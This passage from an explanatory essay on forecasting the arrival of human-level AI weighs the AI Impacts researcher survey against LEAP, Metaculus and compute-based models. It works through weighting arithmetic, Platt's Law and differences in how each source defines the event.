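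Widening suits noise, meaning errors that could as easily be early as late. The format effect can be treated this way, since nobody knows which format is closer to the truth. The published curve is already so wide that this hardly changes it. In 2023 the HLMI forecast reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24. If the waiting times follow a lognormal curve, the standard deviation of their logarithm is ln(24/4) / 1.28, or 1.40. Each format's date differs from the combined date by a factor of about 1.4, which adds an error of ln 1.4, or 0.34. Together they come to

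√(1.40² + 0.34²) ≈ 1.44

The 10% date then moves from 4.0 years away to 3.8. What needs widening is the habit of quoting 2047 on its own.

Moving the dates makes sense when a bias's direction and rough size are known. The shortage of respondents with first degrees from Asia is an example, though correcting for it moves the HLMI date by less than a year. Todd expected a larger correction. He considered the researchers' past forecasts too pessimistic and noted that they would probably give earlier answers if asked again in 2025. In the December 2024 wave, the HLMI date did move from 2047 to 2042. This confirms his guess about their next answers, but it can't show that the earlier date is more accurate.

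Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), warns against moving the dates at all. In his experience, people use a forecast's weakness as an excuse to move it in the direction they already favoured. Some argue that bad forecasters fall for hype, so AI must be further off, while others argue that bad forecasters can't imagine change, so AI must be closer. Alexander adds that the forecasters he knows have already thought hard about both biases, so a reader who corrects their forecasts is replacing hundreds of people's considered guesses with her own.

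This is convincing for a forecaster who has spent months on the question, but less so for a survey respondent who spent a minute or two on HLMI and probably didn't examine her biases. Alexander also wrote before anyone could check most of the 2016 predictions. A small correction based on how accurate those predictions were is different from the one-sided guesswork he objects to.

Giving the survey less weight makes sense if the respondents had no stable opinions. Alexander compares it to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He thinks the wording would not have swayed people with firm views, but that those without them made up an answer on the spot and were influenced by how the question sounded. He suspects that many AI researchers similarly pick whatever number of years sounds right for a problem that is hard but not impossible.

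If so, people asked the same question six years later should give the same number of years, and the predicted date should slip by six years. This is called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that human-level AI always seems to be about 30 years away. Alexander tested it on the 32 narrow tasks. Between 2016 and 2022 the median slip was three years, halfway between the six years that Platt's Law predicts and the zero expected if the predicted dates stayed fixed.

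The HLMI forecast doesn't follow Platt's Law, since its date barely changed over those six years and then moved earlier. The FAOL forecast looks worse, because its date slipped by 28 years, while a forecast that always stayed the same number of years away would have slipped by only six. The case for cutting the weight is therefore stronger for FAOL than for HLMI.

It is easy to penalise the survey twice for the same fault, because widening a source's uncertainty also reduces its weight. Suppose the survey and a rival source are both unbiased and make independent errors, with standard deviations σ₁ for the survey and σ₂ for the rival. The most accurate average of the two gives the survey the weight

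w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the survey and its rival have equal typical errors, w is 0.5. If the reader decides that the wording effects make the survey's typical error twice as large as the rival's, w falls to 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2. She would need a reason beyond the wording effects to go lower.

### A weighted average for 2050

To see what such a cut does to a forecast, take the chance that human-level AI will exist by about 2050. The 2023 survey puts it at roughly 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. The other source can be LEAP, the expert panel that answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Multiplying the two gives

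0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So LEAP's figure is roughly 40%. With weight w on the survey, the combined forecast is

w × survey + (1 − w) × 40%

| Weight on the survey | Using HLMI (50%) | Using FAOL (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 36% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |

Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the HLMI version by three percentage points and raises the FAOL version by six. At equal weights, choosing between HLMI and FAOL changes the result by 15 points, so that choice matters more than how far to discount the AI researchers' answers. A discount also has less effect the closer the survey and LEAP are, and would have had none if they had agreed exactly.

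The 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' products are 45%, 24% and 45%, so their median forecast for 2050 is 45%.

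The events also differ. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a human. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI should therefore come sooner, yet LEAP's experts gave it a lower chance by 2050 than the surveyed researchers gave HLMI. One possible reason is that LEAP's AGI has to be commercially available and most of the panel has to accept it as AGI, either of which could take time.

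LEAP's median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065 all assume that AGI arrives this century, so the median also isn't directly comparable with the survey's 2047. Multiplying by the panel's 80% probability that it will gives chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s. The survey's date is already unconditional, although its gamma curves assume that HLMI will come eventually.

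### How much weight to give

Nobody has shown what weight the surveys should get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that there is "no empirical basis for weighting them". It also cites a study of 95 past AI predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. "No empirical basis" is slightly too strong, because subject experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did in FRI's tournament. But the tournament had only a handful of related questions, which aren't enough to determine a weight.

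The RAND review suggests using forecasts to build scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. A government might prepare one plan for AGI before 2030 and another for AGI after 2050, and agree in advance which developments would make it switch. One suggested trigger is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. This makes plans less dependent on any one forecast. But a government with a limited budget still has to divide it between the plans, which it can't do sensibly without some idea of how likely each scenario is.

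Todd is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers, partly because someone can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. He still gives the survey some weight, along with forecasts from company leaders, Metaculus and two groups of superforecasters. In 80,000 Hours' review, he compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not, where the lack of consensus would be a poor reason to board.

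The comparison holds even under a heavy discount. If a passenger treats the experts' split as a 30% risk, gives it a weight of only 0.2 and otherwise sees no danger, they should still estimate a 6% chance of an explosion, which is ample reason not to board. Because this argument relies on the high stakes, it supports preparing for early AGI but does little to show whether 2047 is a good central estimate.

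In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace lists the experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. She writes that because respondents disagree so widely, individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this doesn't show how good their combined judgment is. She would rather people respond to the forecasts with urgent, more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers.

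Grace also has a use for the survey that doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers disproved it. The survey is also direct evidence of whether AI researchers dismiss the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes, however badly they forecast. But a reader needs some positive reason to trust the average answer as a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive.

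Alexander argues that forecasts like these deserve some weight. Nearly everyone would say that AI able to beat humans at everything is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia, so people who claim to have no forecast still have one. Even the 2022 respondents, whose predictions he considers terrible, did slightly better than chance at guessing which tasks AI would master first. After considering the survey, Metaculus and a computing-based model together, he settled on 10 to 40 years from 2023, with a wide margin for error on both sides. That range excludes FAOL, which he mentions only as an arguable exception.

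### Where the freed weight would go

Discounting the surveys means giving more weight to other sources, which also disagree with each other. In Todd's table, the date by which a group gives AGI a 25% chance ranges from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for the superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament. The surveyed researchers fall in between, at about 2032. Some of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI, and some from when each group answered.

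Distrusting AI researchers is not in itself a reason to expect AI later, because giving their survey less weight can make the combined forecast earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters as of February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The survey's HLMI curve is at about 25% in 2033. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a combined chance of about 38% for that year, and cutting the survey's weight to 0.2 raises it to 45%.

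Metaculus deserves some of the weight more than most alternatives do because it has a track record. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus clearly beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before, though by less on AI questions (a score difference of 0.88) than on all questions (1.25). Its forecast date for AGI also moved much earlier in spring 2022, when Google and DeepMind published new models, and barely changed when ChatGPT appeared. The surveyed researchers moved their date earlier only after ChatGPT, which suggests that Metaculus users noticed the trend sooner.

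But its long-range forecasts have been less stable than the survey's. The site has two popular AGI questions, which Alexander calls "Easy" and "Hard". Easy requires an AI that can pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. Hard requires one that can answer questions on any subject at an expert level, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also include a Turing test, in which the AI has to pass for human in conversation. The forecast for Easy began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, then fell even further in 2022. The survey's HLMI date has never reversed like that.

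Metaculus forecasts also depend on definitions. Todd's figures come from a question with four conditions, including robotics, which matches Hard. He considers the question too strict because the robotics condition could delay the date even if AI can already do most office work. He also considers it too lenient because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to manage long projects or have original scientific ideas. The RAND review argues that forecasting sites have to choose narrow targets so that someone can judge the outcome, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Part of the gap between 2033 and 2047 may therefore come from differences in the questions rather than the forecasters.

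The site's users choose which questions to answer, and Todd thinks the AGI forecasts come from people who are unusually interested in AI. The critics' worry about who responds to the survey applies more strongly to these forecasts, because AI Impacts at least starts from a fixed list of authors and can compare those who answer with those who don't.

LEAP avoids some of these problems by following a fixed panel, but its organisers selected the experts, and its 2050 date comes from only one wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the target as outperforming the 90th percentile professional, but a footnote in the same summary describes it as outperforming the best humans. A dispute over another LEAP question ended with a correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel.

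Explicit models have assumptions that are easier to examine, but their forecasts haven't been much steadier than the surveys'. Ajeya Cotra's model compares the computing power needed to train AI with that of the human brain. In 2020 it gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. That 12-year shift is almost as large as the survey's jump after ChatGPT. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, as the RAND review notes, and modest changes to such inputs can move the result by decades.

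Spreading the freed weight over several sources is therefore safer than giving it all to one. Even then, forecasters who follow the same AI news and read one another's work could all be wrong in the same direction.
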